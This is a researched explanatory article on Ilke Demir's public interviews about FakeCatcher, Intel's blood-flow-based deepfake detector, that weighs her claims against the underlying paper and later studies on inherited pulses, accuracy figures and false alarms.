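# Ilke Demir's interviews and podcasts on deepfake detection

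## How Demir explained FakeCatcher to the public

Ilke Demir is a computer scientist who works on detecting deepfakes, which are videos, images or recordings made or altered with deep learning to depict people or actions that are not real. With Umur Ciftci of Binghamton University, Demir designed FakeCatcher, a program that checks whether a video of a face is genuine by looking for the faint colour changes that blood flow causes in skin. *FakeCatcher* (Ciftci, Demir and Yin, 2019) describes the method for other researchers. In November 2022, Intel announced a detection platform based on the method, which runs on a server, handles up to 72 video streams at once and, by the company's figures, is 96% accurate. Demir, by then a senior staff research scientist at Intel Labs, did most of the explaining. Demir had previously earned a doctorate at Purdue University and worked with Pixar, Facebook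 and the start-up DeepScale, and has since founded a company called Cauth AI, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Speaker Bio*.

Most of the interviews followed the launch, though the earliest seems to have come about a year before it. In rough order of date, the main ones are these:

- Deep Dhillon interviewed Demir for Your AI Injection, a podcast about putting AI to use in organisations. The transcript, Xyonix's *Exploring Deepfake Detection and the Erosion of Social Trust with Ilke Demir*, has no date, but autumn 2021 fits best. Dhillon mentions the dark Seattle fall and the Capitol riot of January 2021, and places the FakeCatcher publication in the previous year (a journal published it in 2020). Demir still speaks of a real-time platform as a hope.
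- VentureBeat, which writes for people in technology and business, spoke to Demir in the week of the launch.
- IT professionals could read ITPro's *How Intel's FakeCatcher hopes to eradicate real-time deepfakes*, which came out some time after the launch.
- Camille Morhardt interviewed Demir for Intel's own technology podcast. Cybersecurity Inside (2023) lists the episode under 16 January 2023. The conversation itself is probably older: Demir mentions the denial of a rumour about Bruce Willis's deepfake rights as news of the past few days, and VentureBeat was already calling that rumour untrue in November.
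- Emerj (2023) released an episode with Demir on 31 January, in a series for business leaders without technical training.
- Charlie Guarino's questions in TechChannel's *A Deep Dive Into Deep Fakes With Dr. Ilke Demir* came from the world of business computing. This undated episode followed the launch, since Demir describes the finished platform.
- Kimberly Nevala, an adviser at the software company SAS, hosted Pondering AI's *Generative AI* for listeners interested in the ethics of the technology. The two discuss test results from January 2023 as recent, which puts the recording early in that year.
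- The general public met FakeCatcher in July 2023, through the BBC's *Intel's deepfake detector tested on real and fake videos*.

There were others, among them an interview with The Egyptian Gazette.

### What counts as a deepfake

Demir's definition of a deepfake hardly changed between interviews. On TechChannel, Demir described it as any media in which "the actor or the action of the actor is not real", whether video, picture, voice or a mixture of them. When Nevala asked whether intent is part of the definition, Demir answered that people tend to say "synthetic data" when the purpose is harmless and "deepfakes" when it is to deceive, though the techniques are the same. A fake is "deep" because a deep neural network, or something of similar complexity, produced it.

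Demir's account starts in 2014 with generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one neural network produces images, another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Early results were blurry grey faces. By the time of the interviews, Demir told Morhardt, a user could control head pose, lighting, skin tone and expression.

Demir's definition of a deepfake covers more than FakeCatcher can detect. The tool needs video with some visible skin, so it cannot assess a cloned voice or a single forged photograph, though both are deepfakes by her definition.

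### The watermark of being human

Most detectors of the period were large networks trained on real and fake videos to find whatever differences separated the two, perhaps a visible seam around the face or mismatched eyes. In the conversation that Intel published, Demir said that this approach works in some cases but gave reasons to distrust it. The networks fit too closely to the fakes in their training data, so they do poorly on fakes from elsewhere, and an attacker can fool them with small, deliberate changes to a video. Demir proposed looking instead for something that every video of a real person has.

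Demir summed up this idea as "the watermark of being human" in interviews with Morhardt and the BBC, and Nevala quoted the phrase back to Demir on Pondering AI. Intel used the same theme in its publicity. Its launch announcement described FakeCatcher as "assessing what makes us human", and it titled a page promoting the technology *Intel's Certified Human*. Emerj advertised its episode with the question "What makes us human?"

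In interviews for more technical audiences, at ITPro and TechChannel, Demir spoke of looking for "priors", meaning facts about real videos that one can rely on before examining any particular video. Demir knew of research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on reading blood flow from ordinary footage, suspected that deepfakes would lack the signal, and brought in Ciftci, an expert on it.

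In their paper, Ciftci and colleagues had instead compared real videos to genuine banknotes, which carry a stamp from a process that forgers do not know. In this analogy, real videos carry a stamp from the "physics and biology of the real world", which generative models have "yet to replicate". The two comparisons are similar, since watermarks help protect banknotes, but the banknote version implies that the stamp is reliable only until forgers work out how to make it. "Watermark of being human" omits that condition and makes a technical lead sound like a permanent fact about people. The term is also slightly confusing, because engineers already use "watermark" for a mark that software hides in a file. Demir used it that way later in the same conversation with Morhardt, when they discussed records of where media comes from.

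Demir does keep the "yet" when she talks about an arms race between those who generate fakes and those who detect them. She told both Dhillon and Morhardt that this race is why detectors go out of date. In VentureBeat, the comparison came instead from Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester, who predicted "a long evolutionary arms race" a few lines after Demir had explained why forgers could not, for the moment, imitate the blood-flow signal.

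Demir's simplest and most frequent explanation was that as the heart pumps blood, the skin changes colour too slightly for viewers to notice, but a computer can measure the change. Demir called the change "computationally visible" in the interview with VentureBeat, and gave versions of the explanation to Dhillon, Morhardt, Guarino and Nevala. For Dhillon's listeners, Demir also described an MIT demonstration in which software exaggerates the colour changes in a video of a baby until anyone can see the skin flush and pale with each heartbeat.

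### From a face to a verdict

This kind of measurement is called photoplethysmography (PPG), and it tracks blood flow through changes in the light that skin absorbs or reflects. Medical researchers developed the remote version, which needs only a camera, to monitor patients without attaching anything to them. Demir usually said that veins change colour with their oxygen content, which is a simplification. The signal comes mainly from the amount of blood under the skin, which rises with each heartbeat, and the extra blood absorbs a little more light.

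In interviews, Demir explained the rest of the method in a few sentences. FakeCatcher collects PPG signals from many places on the face, turns them into maps, and uses a neural network to classify the maps as real or fake. The published method has more steps, which explain much of how it can work.

FakeCatcher cuts a video into segments, normally of 128 frames, or a little over four seconds. In each frame it finds the face and its landmarks, then uses them to mark off a region in the middle of the face, which Ciftci and colleagues chose because it is the most reliable when the head turns. Because this region has an irregular outline that shifts as the person moves, the program divides it into triangles and stretches them to fill a fixed rectangle. This keeps each piece of skin in the same place from frame to frame. The program then splits the rectangle into 32 equal patches. Demir explained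 most of this to ITPro's readers, including the landmarks and the grid, and VentureBeat reported the number of patches.

Each patch yields one PPG signal, with one number per frame. Ciftci and colleagues calculated it from colour differences because such signals are more reliable when the lighting varies. The program rescales the numbers to run from 0 to 255, like pixel brightness, and stacks the signals into a small picture called a PPG map, with one row for each patch and one column for each frame. In a real video, all 32 rows should rise and fall together because a single heart drives them. A fake video's generator is designed to make the face look right, but nothing keeps these invisible changes synchronised.

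The program then adds a second block of the same size, which records how much of each patch's signal varies slowly and how much varies quickly. Demir said little about this block in interviews beyond the word "spectral", but adding it raised accuracy by about five percentage points on one collection of test videos and by eight on another.

A convolutional neural network, a type that recognises patterns in images, classifies the finished map. It is tiny for the field, with three convolutional layers and two ordinary ones. FakeCatcher then combines the results for all the segments into one verdict on the whole video, so that a few seconds with a sudden movement or a passing shadow do not determine the result.

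Intel advertised results "in milliseconds", which can only refer to computing time, because the program needs a few seconds of footage before it has a map to classify. Demir told Nevala that FakeCatcher checks whether the left and right cheek show the same signal. That description fits an earlier stage of the research better than the final network. Ciftci and colleagues began with the two cheeks and the middle of the face, from which they drew 126 measurements for a simpler kind of classifier. That classifier labeled too many real videos as fake, because camera movement and uneven light had corrupted the signals. Such disturbances tend to affect only part of a face, so the researchers switched to many small patches, where most rows of the map can still match when a shadow has corrupted a few.

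### Is it really measuring a pulse?

"We are looking at your heart rate basically," Demir told Morhardt. This was a simplification, since FakeCatcher never calculates a heart rate. To calculate one from video, software has to clean the signal until little besides a plausible pulse remains. Ciftci and colleagues deliberately skipped part of this cleaning because some of what a heart-rate monitor would discard as noise was useful for spotting fakes.

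In one experiment, Demir and her colleagues paired real videos with fakes made from them, then tried to pick the real one in each pair by measuring how well the signals from different parts of the face agreed. They chose correctly 95.15% of the time using all frequencies, and 88.51% of the time using only those of an ordinary heartbeat, about 63 to 182 beats a minute. Using only frequencies above 280 a minute, faster than a healthy heart beats, they chose correctly 94.92% of the time.

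The frequency band that excludes the heartbeat did better than the one that contains it. Fainter overtones of the pulse may reach the higher band, so blood flow could contribute something there. But it is more likely that much of the difference between real and fake videos is noise that the generator leaves behind.

 

This blurs the contrast that Demir drew between FakeCatcher and its rivals. FakeCatcher also trains on labelled real and fake videos, and it also benefits from flaws in the fakes. It differs in that its network receives only the PPG map, not the face. Ciftci and colleagues tested whether this matters by training the same small network in three ways on about 140 videos from the internet and their counterparts. It scored 46.89% on whole frames, 54.56% on cropped faces and 87.62% on PPG maps. The comparison is not quite even because a map covers several seconds and a frame only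 an instant, but a network designed for sequences of frames did no better than chance either. Turning the face into blood-flow signals clearly helps, though it is unclear exactly what the network detects in them.

### Real or fake, but not who

Morhardt wondered whether detectors would eventually recognise individuals by their heartbeats. Demir said the team was not attempting this. An accurately measured heart rate might help to identify someone, but the camera, the lighting and shadows from passing objects all disturb the signal, and recovering a personal signature from ordinary video is very hard. FakeCatcher instead checks whether the signals across a face are consistent with one another, as they are in real people.

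Demir thought this was enough for most purposes. Deepfakes usually impersonate a particular person, so a viewer who learns that a video of a politician is fake also learns that it does not show the politician. But a video of someone with a real pulse can still mislead, because it may show a human impersonator or be an old clip of the politician with a false caption.

### The googly eyes

In *Where Do Deep Fakes Look?*, Demir and Çiftçi (2021) describe a separate detector that uses only the eyes. They chose the eyes partly because methods that depend on skin lose accuracy under heavy make-up or in bad light. When a person looks at an object, lines drawn outwards from the two pupils meet at that object. In a deepfake, small errors in pupil position or gaze direction can make the lines miss each other. The program calculates the point closest to both lines, then checks that this point lies in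 front of the face and that the gap between the lines is small.

Demir called the fault "googly eyes" when speaking to Morhardt, Nevala and the BBC. The name describes the geometry well but exaggerates the appearance, since Demir told Morhardt that the effect is not that visible. It also leaves out most of what the detector uses. Demir and Çiftçi measured the colour and size of the iris and pupil, compared the left eye with the right, and followed all these values over time. In one fake, the difference in area between the two irises varied over a range of 30 square millimetres. Other fakes lacked the quick jumps that real eyes make. A neural network trained on these measurements reached 99.27% accuracy on DeeperForensics, a collection of videos filmed under controlled conditions, and 80% on deepfakes from the internet.

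Demir wanted viewers to see the results of several such detectors side by side, so that they would have reasons to weigh and not just a label. On Pondering AI, she gave the example of a video that might score 96% fake on blood flow, 92% on gaze and 100% on motion. The BBC's report described the blood-flow and gaze detectors, which are separate programs, as a single system.

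## Whether a deepfake can carry a human pulse

Demir told interviewers two different things about the pulse in a deepfake, sometimes in the same sentence. In Binghamton University's *Best way to detect 'deepfake' videos?*, which must date from early 2021 or before because it names Bob Swan as Intel's chief executive, Demir said of deepfakes that "there is no consistency for heartbeats and there is no pulse information". The second half is the stronger claim, that a fake face has no pulse. The first half requires only that the signals from different parts of a fake face don't match.

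Most audiences heard one claim or the other. The BBC reported Demir as making the strong claim, that faces created by deepfakes don't give out these signals. On Intel's podcast, Demir made the narrower claim, that real people's PPG signals are consistent across their faces. Demir told Dhillon something similar, describing the signals in fake videos as being "everywhere", with "no structure", according to Xyonix's transcript, which implies that fake videos do contain something to measure. Ciftci and colleagues also kept mostly to the narrower claim in their paper, reporting that biological signals "are not coherently preserved" across the parts of a synthetic face.

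A single deepfake with a readable human pulse would disprove the strong claim, but disproving the narrower one would also require the pulse to be as consistent across the face as a pulse in a real video.

### Why Demir thought a pulse was hard to copy

The blood-flow signal is "almost impossible to replicate", Demir told ITPro. Between that interview and the one with Dhillon, she gave three reasons.

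A forger would have to get the signal right in space, time and frequency at once. Every patch of skin has to follow the same heartbeat, the beat has to stay steady from one second to the next, and the mixture of slow and fast changes has to match. Demir told Dhillon that gaze would be easier to fake, because someone could include the features a gaze detector uses in a generator's training.

Doing the same with a pulse is harder because of how neural networks learn. During training, a loss function scores the network's output, and backpropagation works back through every calculation to find how each of the network's internal settings should change to improve the score. This only works if every step is differentiable, meaning the software can calculate how much a tiny change in the input would alter the result. The process that extracts PPG signals is not differentiable, so a forger cannot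 simply use it in a loss function. "You cannot backpropagate," Demir told ITPro. In Xyonix's transcript, which is automated and has many errors, the explanation is that extraction is not a linear process. That can't be the obstacle, since neural networks are not linear either.

A forger might get around this by training a second network to imitate the extraction, since networks are differentiable. Demir answered that this would take a very large collection of faces with measured pulses, covering all ages and skin tones, and that the existing collections had only 30 or 40 people. The standard collections are still about that size. Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir (2026) used two of them in *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues*, with 39 and 42 people. But networks that read a pulse from video now exist. Yang and colleagues used one called PhysFormer, and its heart rates for real videos were off by an average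 of only 3.13 beats a minute. A forger could try training a generator against a network like that, though it might work badly on people unlike those in its training data.

Demir told ITPro that if better data appeared, perhaps from a hospital, Intel could upgrade its model to work with probabilities, based on correlations in the PPG data. She said a fake would then have to be even closer to perfect.

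Ciftci and colleagues were more cautious in their paper, which described how to defeat their own detector. They proposed a "BioGAN", a GAN with an extra network that checks whether the generated faces preserve biological signals, and they wanted to build it themselves. They wrote that developing it "puts an expiration date on this work", though they added that a differentiable version of the signal extraction "is not straightforward". According to Binghamton University, Intel Studios hoped to reverse-engineer the FakeCatcher data and give its own digital people more realistic biological markers. ITPro reported that deepfake software could not "yet" correct for PPG, but did not mention that FakeCatcher's designers already had a plan for software that could.

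In Binghamton University's article, Ciftci was "not too worried" about forgers learning from the published method. Ciftci said that someone who didn't know the science could not get past the detector without "significant software changes". Ciftci assumed, as Demir did in her three reasons, that a forger has to manufacture a pulse.

### A pulse from the driver video

In April 2025, a group in Berlin showed that a deepfake can carry a human pulse even when the forger doesn't try to add one. For *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!*, Seibold, Wisotzky, Beckmann and colleagues (2025) filmed 12 people in a studio under even white light as they talked, read and chatted with a supervisor. For some of them, the researchers also recorded an electrocardiogram, which traces the heart's electrical activity, to measure their true heart rate.

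They then made 858 face-swapped fakes by training a separate network for each pair of people. Each network compresses a picture of a face and redraws it as either person, so footage of one comes out with the other's face and the original expressions. They made another 32 fakes with DeepFaceLive, a free program that swaps faces in real time.

To find a pulse, their software lined up the face in every frame and averaged the skin colour across the whole face, ten seconds at a time. It kept only frequencies between 42 and 180 beats a minute and subtracted the background signal, so that it would not mistake flicker in the recording for a heartbeat. It took the strongest remaining frequency as the heart rate.

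For the real videos, this heart rate was off by an average of 1.80 beats a minute. A fake has no true heart rate, so Seibold and colleagues compared the rate found in each fake with the measured pulse of the person in the driver video. The average error was 1.85 beats a minute for their own face swaps and 3.24 for those made with DeepFaceLive. These fakes carried the pulse of the person whose face the software had replaced.

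They also checked how closely the heart rate in each fake followed the one in its driver video over time. On a scale where 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they are unrelated, the median correlation was 0.55 for their own swaps and 0.89 for DeepFaceLive's. The two measures rank the methods in opposite order, so they don't show which method preserves the pulse better. They do show that Fraunhofer HHI, the institute where the researchers work, exaggerated when it said in its press release *Deepfakes Now Have a Heartbeat* (2025) that the heart-rate patterns "matched exactly".

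This kind of fake starts from real footage and keeps its expressions, head movements and lighting. The faint colour change that comes with each heartbeat presumably carries over too, though it gets weaker. In one original video, the pulse at 59 beats a minute was twice as strong as a flicker at 150 a minute that also appeared in the background, while in the fake the two were about equal.

The obstacles Demir describes don't prevent a deepfake from inheriting a pulse, because nobody has to write a loss function for it, collect PPG data or even know that skin changes colour with the heartbeat.

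Demir may still have been right about many of the fakes she had worked with. Seibold and colleagues point out that earlier research mostly used videos of low image quality. When they examined fakes from FaceForensics++, an older public collection on which Ciftci and colleagues had tested FakeCatcher, the correlation with the driver video ranged from −0.23 to 0.91. Some of those fakes seem to have kept the pulse and others to have lost it, though the footage may have been too poor to tell.

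Even so, there were reasons for doubt before Demir gave any of these interviews. Seibold and colleagues cite 2019 research that found something resembling a heart rate in deepfakes. They also cite a paper from the same year in which Ciftci and Yin, two of FakeCatcher's three designers, deliberately gave synthetic faces a pulse.

Later work suggests that fakes made with software other than the Berlin group's can also inherit a pulse. Yang and colleagues used two other programs, FaceFusion and SimSwap, to make 594 face swaps from videos of people who had worn a pulse sensor. The average error in heart rate rose from 3.13 beats a minute in the real videos to 5.70 in the swaps, which means that much of the pulse survived. They also made 594 videos by motion transfer, which animates one person with movements taken from a video of somebody else. In these, the average error measured against the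 pulse of the person shown was 12.51 beats a minute, so motion transfer mostly destroys that person's pulse. Whether any of the pulse of the person supplying the movements gets through is unknown, because nobody had measured it.

### How much of Demir's case survives

The Berlin study disproves the strong claim, at least for good face swaps, but it doesn't show that such videos fool FakeCatcher. Popular Science reported in *Scientists warn deepfakes are about to become undetectable* that detectors trained to look for a pulse had mistaken these fakes for real videos, but Seibold and colleagues report no such test and did not run FakeCatcher. They also measured a single pulse averaged over the whole face, which removes the differences between patches that FakeCatcher depends on.

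The researchers' conclusion is compatible with something close to Demir's narrower claim. Peter Eisert, one of the researchers, told Dijkstra (2025), who covered the study for the journal's publisher, that current deepfakes may have a realistic heartbeat but lack "physiologically realistic variations in blood flow across space and time within the face".

Eisert's test differs slightly from Demir's. Demir stressed agreement between the pulses in the left and right cheeks, while Eisert was interested in realistic variation, because each beat reaches some parts of the face slightly before others. A face swap that gave every patch of the face exactly the same inherited pulse might pass a test for agreement but fail one for realistic flow.

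Seibold and colleagues tested their own detector, which uses maps of local blood flow. It reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 87.4% on part of their collection. AUROC is the chance that a detector will give a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real video, so guessing scores 50% and perfect ranking scores 100%. This detector would misrank about one such pair in eight. That is promising for a first attempt, but far too unreliable to settle whether a particular video is real.

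Yang and colleagues got similar results when they trained a detector on PhysFormer's pulse-related measurements alone. Its AUROC was 89.27% on face swaps and 95.29% on motion transfer. A detector that used only expressions, head position and gaze scored 51.16% on the face swaps, about the same as guessing, because the swaps keep the real person's movements. So a deepfake with an inherited pulse can still contain damage that a detector can use. But these measurements, too, were averages over the whole face, so we can't tell from them whether the damage is the mismatch between regions that Demir described.

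Neither Demir nor Ciftci seems to have replied publicly to the Berlin study.

### Frequencies too fast for a heart

FakeCatcher might also catch a fake with an inherited pulse for a reason that has little to do with blood. In their experiment on paired videos, Ciftci and colleagues did better with frequencies too fast for a heart than with those of a normal heartbeat. When they added all the other frequencies, including the heartbeat range, to the fast ones, they got only three more of the 1,320 test segments right.

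This makes "looking at your heart rate" hard to defend, even as a simplified account of how the method distinguishes real videos from fake ones. It also means FakeCatcher's successes were never good evidence that deepfakes lack a pulse.

The researchers had skipped some of the usual cleaning on purpose, to preserve what they called "subtle generative noise". They kept everything from 0.7 to 14 Hz because no single frequency range clearly contained all of the noise.

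Other researchers have since asked what PPG detectors in general respond to. D'Amelio, Lanzarotti, Patania and colleagues (2023) noted in *On using rPPG signals for DeepFake detection* that measuring a pulse requires video with little or no compression, yet the published detectors had done remarkably well on heavily compressed videos.

Talking-face deepfakes are the best test of the theory. Software makes them by animating one still photograph to match a recording of speech, so they have no driver video from which to inherit a pulse. If a missing pulse reveals deepfakes, it should reveal these. Othmane Harraq and Tamer Aldwairi of Temple University first tried this in *PulseGuard* (2026), where a detector using PPG signals reached an AUROC of 82.6% across seven generators, ranging from 61.7% on the hardest to 93.7% on the easiest.

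A few months later, in *Pulse or Provenance?*, Harraq and Aldwairi (2026) acknowledged that their earlier work had not established that the signal came from a heart. They then tested a simple colour-difference signal, similar in kind to FakeCatcher's, on a collection with 22 forgery methods. On talking-face videos, the signal had an AUROC of 99.8%, and the result was the same when they took it from the background, where there is no blood. RhythmFormer, a network designed to measure a pulse, reached only 86.9%.

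Ciftci and colleagues had not run this check. They tried other networks on whole frames but not their own method, because "there is no biological signal in the background". The comparison would have been informative because the background has no such signal.

Harraq and Aldwairi also separated the frequencies, and in all four groups of fakes the range above the heartbeat worked better:

| Fakes | AUROC, 0.7–4 Hz (heart rates) | AUROC, 4–12 Hz (faster) |
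|---|---|---|
| Talking faces | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Reenactment (a still face animated with someone else's movements) | 80.9% | 99.6% |
| Newer collection's face swaps | 54.7% | 79.8% |
| FaceForensics++ | 50.0% | 63.7% |

They suspect flicker is the cause. Software that animates a still picture makes small colour errors in each frame, and the errors in one frame are unrelated to those in the next. To test this, they regenerated 199 real videos. When a program called LivePortrait animated a face from the first frame alone, the detector could tell the copy from the original with an AUROC of up to 93.1%. When the program rebuilt each frame from itself, the AUROC fell to 58.2%, not much better than guessing.

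Harraq and Aldwairi did not test FakeCatcher, so their results don't apply to it directly. They used one averaged signal, whereas FakeCatcher compares 32 patches, and their real test videos showed only nine people. On face swaps, where most of the picture is genuine footage, the face was also more useful than the background (88.8% against 72.0%). Still, FakeCatcher's filter lets through most of the fast frequencies these detectors relied on, and its designers' own experiment suggests a similar conclusion.

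If FakeCatcher works like this, Demir's three reasons are irrelevant, because a forger would not need to copy a pulse. Harraq and Aldwairi added an artificial pulse to the signals from talking-face fakes, and the share that passed as real rose only from 2.0% to 2.5%. When they instead filtered out everything above 8 Hz, 97% passed. They changed only the extracted signals, though, and removing the flicker from a finished video without degrading the picture may be harder.

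## The 96% accuracy figure and the BBC's test

Intel's launch announcement did not name the videos used to calculate the 96% accuracy figure. Some journalists then described the figure as the share of deepfakes that the tool catches. Gizmodo's *Intel Says Its Deepfake Detector Has 96% Accuracy* said the tool could spot a deepfake "96% of the time", and ITPro wrote that it detects deepfakes in 96% of cases. But accuracy is the share of all videos, real and fake, that a detector labels correctly. A detector can catch nearly every fake and still be inaccurate because it flags many real videos as fake.

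The figure comes from a single test in the FakeCatcher paper, on a collection called Face Forensics. One program, Face2Face, made all the fakes in it, and Ciftci and colleagues considered it "a clean dataset perfect for initial experiments". They tested FakeCatcher on four other collections as well:

| Collection | Overall accuracy | Real videos passed | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| UADFV (49 real videos, 49 fakes) | 97.36% | 94.93% | 100% |
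| Face Forensics | 96% | 94.24% | 97.75% |
| FaceForensics++ (four kinds of fake) | 94.65% | 88.25% | 96.25% |
| Celeb-DF (celebrity face swaps) | 91.50% | 76.40% | 99.41% |
| The researchers' own 142 online videos | 91.07% | 85.26% | 96.89% |

The 96% figure is a real result, but it is the second best of five. Binghamton University more cautiously described the accuracy as "above 90%", which is true of all five results.

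The overall accuracy figures also depend on the mix of real and fake videos. FaceForensics++ has four fakes for every real video, and FakeCatcher identifies fakes more accurately than real videos. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy on that dataset would have been 92.25% instead of 94.65%.

The online collection is probably the best guide to ordinary use. Its videos came from news articles, other media and research presentations, so they vary in resolution, compression, lighting and make-up. But the researchers trained FakeCatcher on 60% of them, which left only about 57 for the test. (Getting 51 right out of 56 would give 91.07%.) With so few videos, the true accuracy on material like this could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 96%.

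### Unfamiliar videos

In all five tests, FakeCatcher had trained on other videos from the same collection. A video that someone finds on social media doesn't come from a collection it has trained on. When Ciftci and colleagues trained FakeCatcher on Face Forensics, the collection that gave Intel its 96% figure, and tested it on their online videos, accuracy fell to 67.61%, or 96 videos out of 142. Guessing would get about half of them right.

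Accuracy on the online videos rose with more varied training data, to 82.39% with Celeb-DF and 84.51% with FaceForensics++. The researchers concluded that FakeCatcher learns better from a small, diverse collection than from a large one from a single source. That seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that the method "does not depend on the source, generator, or properties of the fake content". Intel may have trained its commercial version on a wider mix, though its launch announcement gave no details.

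### Where 99% comes from

The paper's highest accuracy, 99.39%, was on the easier task of picking the real video out of a pair. The two videos in a pair have much the same movements and lighting, so a difference in how well their signals agree probably comes from the forgery. Someone checking a suspicious video rarely has the original to compare it with. When the researchers applied the same kind of measurement to one video at a time, accuracy dropped to 68.93%. Even with pairs, accuracy was only 83.55% on the online collection.

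When Dhillon asked how effective the detectors were, Demir was more careful than Intel's publicity and said it depends on the dataset. Xyonix's transcript gives a range from about 90–93% up to 99% on academic datasets. Demir told Dhillon that this was for whole videos, not single frames. The lower end of the range agrees with the paper, but the upper end is above the paper's best result for judging single videos, which is 97.92% on UADFV after training on FaceForensics++. Demir may have been thinking of the pairs, or of tests that the team had not published.

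### The BBC tries it

In July 2023, the BBC tested the system at Intel's offices in Silicon Valley with about a dozen clips of Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Some were real and others were deepfakes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Most of the fakes were lip-synced, meaning that someone had altered the voice and mouth in real footage.

The system caught every fake except one. It also labelled several of the real clips as fake.

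Lip-synced fakes should be hard for a detector that looks for a missing pulse, because most of the face is real. The system caught nearly all of them, but this is less impressive because it also labelled real clips as fake. A detector that labels most clips fake will catch most fakes, and the BBC did not publish the counts needed to show how far this explains the result. The gaze detector may also have contributed, since the BBC treated the two programs as one system. Intel reports 92.48% accuracy for the gaze detector on FaceForensics++, slightly below FakeCatcher's figure.

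The BBC pointed out that blood flow is harder to detect in pixelated video. It also noted that the system doesn't analyze sound, so the system flagged as fake some clips that seemed fairly obviously real from the voice. Analyzing the audio might have corrected those mistakes, but its absence doesn't explain why the system classified the faces as fake.

When the BBC asked Demir about the false alarms, she replied that verifying a video as fake and telling people "be careful, this may be fake" are "weighted differently". The BBC took this to mean that the system was being overly cautious, on the view that it is better to flag some real videos than to miss fakes.

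Matt Groh, a deepfake researcher at Northwestern University, accepted Intel's numbers but doubted "whether the stats are relevant to real world contexts". Groh and other researchers wanted an independent analysis because Intel was setting its own test.

Intel did run what it called a "wild" test, with a success rate of 91%. According to the BBC, it used 140 fake videos and their real counterparts, or about 280 videos in all. The online collection in the FakeCatcher paper has only 142 videos, including both real and fake. For some of the fakes, the researchers couldn't find the original and substituted a similar real video. The success rate on this collection was also 91%, which suggests that it is the same test and that the BBC doubled its size, though Intel could have assembled a larger set later. In either case the developers picked the videos, so Groh's objection stands, and their own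 67.61% result supports it better than anything in the BBC's report.

### A preference for false alarms

Anyone who had read the paper could have expected the false alarms. In all five collections, FakeCatcher correctly identified a larger share of the fakes than of the real videos. On Celeb-DF, it missed fewer than 1% of the fakes but flagged almost a quarter of the real videos as fake. On the online collection, it missed about 3% of the fakes and flagged about 15% of the real videos.

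Ciftci and colleagues called this a "slight general tendency", which understates it. They blamed movement and lighting, as they had for their first classifier. For Celeb-DF, they also blamed an imbalance in the data, which had 6.34 fake videos for every real one.

They also argued that false alarms can be tolerated in systems where a person checks whatever the detector flags, because a false alarm takes some of that person's time, while a missed fake gets through. But they recognised that too many false alarms "may overwhelm the system towards manually checking everything".

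How quickly a website reaches that limit depends on how rare fakes are. Suppose people upload 10,000 videos of faces and 100 are fake. At the rates for the online collection, FakeCatcher would catch about 97 of the fakes but also flag 14.74% of the 9,900 real videos, or about 1,459. Only about 6% of its 1,556 flags would be correct.

This could still be useful to a site with human reviewers, who would have 1,556 videos to check rather than 10,000, with nearly all the fakes among them. However, the reviewers would need some other way to tell the fakes from the real videos. If the site skipped the review and attached a warning to every flagged video, it would put warnings on about 15 real videos for each fake. Demir's distinction between a warning and a verdict doesn't solve this, because people who keep seeing mistaken warnings are likely to ignore them.

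Even with the better rates from Face Forensics, the source of the 96% figure, FakeCatcher would flag about 98 fakes and 570 real videos, so only about 15% of its flags would be right. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a program that approved every upload would be 99% accurate but catch no fakes.

FakeCatcher's flags would be right much more often for a journalist checking clips that already seem suspicious. If half of those clips are fake and FakeCatcher performs as it did on the online collection, about 87% of its flags would be right. Intel suggested using it both in newsrooms and to screen uploads to social media, but the evidence better supports using it in newsrooms.

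### Blur, compression and changing light

Demir told ITPro that smoothing a face, as a forger or someone using a beauty filter might do, would not defeat FakeCatcher because smoothing is "a linear operator". Roughly, it replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. This may weaken the face's faint colour changes, but if the colour of both cheeks rises and falls together beforehand, it should still do so afterwards.

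The paper partly supports this. Ciftci and colleagues blurred the Celeb-DF videos by different amounts and measured accuracy again. Gaussian blur is linear in Demir's sense, but a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of those around it, is not.

| Area used for each pixel | Accuracy, Gaussian blur | Accuracy, median filter |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | 91.50% | 91.50% |
| 3 × 3 pixels | 91.31% | 88.41% |
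| 5 × 5 | 88.61% | 83.01% |
| 7 × 7 | 85.13% | 71.42% |
| 9 × 9 | 70.84% | 65.44% |
| 11 × 11 | 65.44% | 65.25% |

FakeCatcher remains accurate under light Gaussian blur, as Demir said it should. The median filter reduces its accuracy more at every size, so her answer may not hold for every face-smoothing filter.

The rates for real and fake Celeb-DF videos imply that about 66% of the test videos were fake, so a program that called every video fake would have scored about the same as FakeCatcher did in the bottom row. With that much blur, FakeCatcher was apparently no longer telling real videos from fake ones. The researchers replied that such heavy blur changes a picture so much that its authenticity hardly matters. That is fair for a deliberate edit, but less so for poor footage of a real event, where authenticity may matter a great deal.

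Demir acknowledged to ITPro that a version of FakeCatcher trained only on uncompressed videos did worse on compressed ones, which lose detail to make the files smaller. Demir said that adding compressed videos to the training brought accuracy back "on par with our original results", but gave no figures. Heavy compression cut the AUROC of Harraq and Aldwairi's simpler detector on talking-face fakes from 99.8% to 85.7%. Retraining raised it to 93.1%, recovering about half the loss. That result supports retraining as a remedy, but not Demir's claim of a full recovery. The need to retrain also means that FakeCatcher depends on its training videos, a weakness Demir criticised in rival detectors.

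The one serious weakness ITPro reported was constantly changing light. Its writer played this down with the example of a fraudster running a strobe light during a video call, which would look suspicious anyway. But changing light can also make a real video look fake. This might happen with footage of a politician in a moving car or a crowd under stage lights.

Outside analysts had raised related doubts at the launch. In TechTarget's *Intel deepfake detector raises questions*, Darin Stewart of Gartner wondered how much the method depended on "visual alignment". It was also unclear whether FakeCatcher would work on a face in profile. Rowan Curran of Forrester said nobody had yet shown whether lighting mattered or the tool worked for people of all racial and ethnic backgrounds. Intel told TechTarget that tests on a sample dataset had found no significant difference between genders or skin colours.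 The article included no figures, so readers could not judge the size of the sample or what Intel counted as significant.

### Tests outside the laboratory

Nobody outside the project seems to have published a full evaluation of FakeCatcher since Groh asked for one. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) has since presented suitable material, a set of more than 50,000 images, videos and audio files for testing detectors. The researchers come from Microsoft, Groh's university and the human rights organisation WITNESS, though Groh is not among them.

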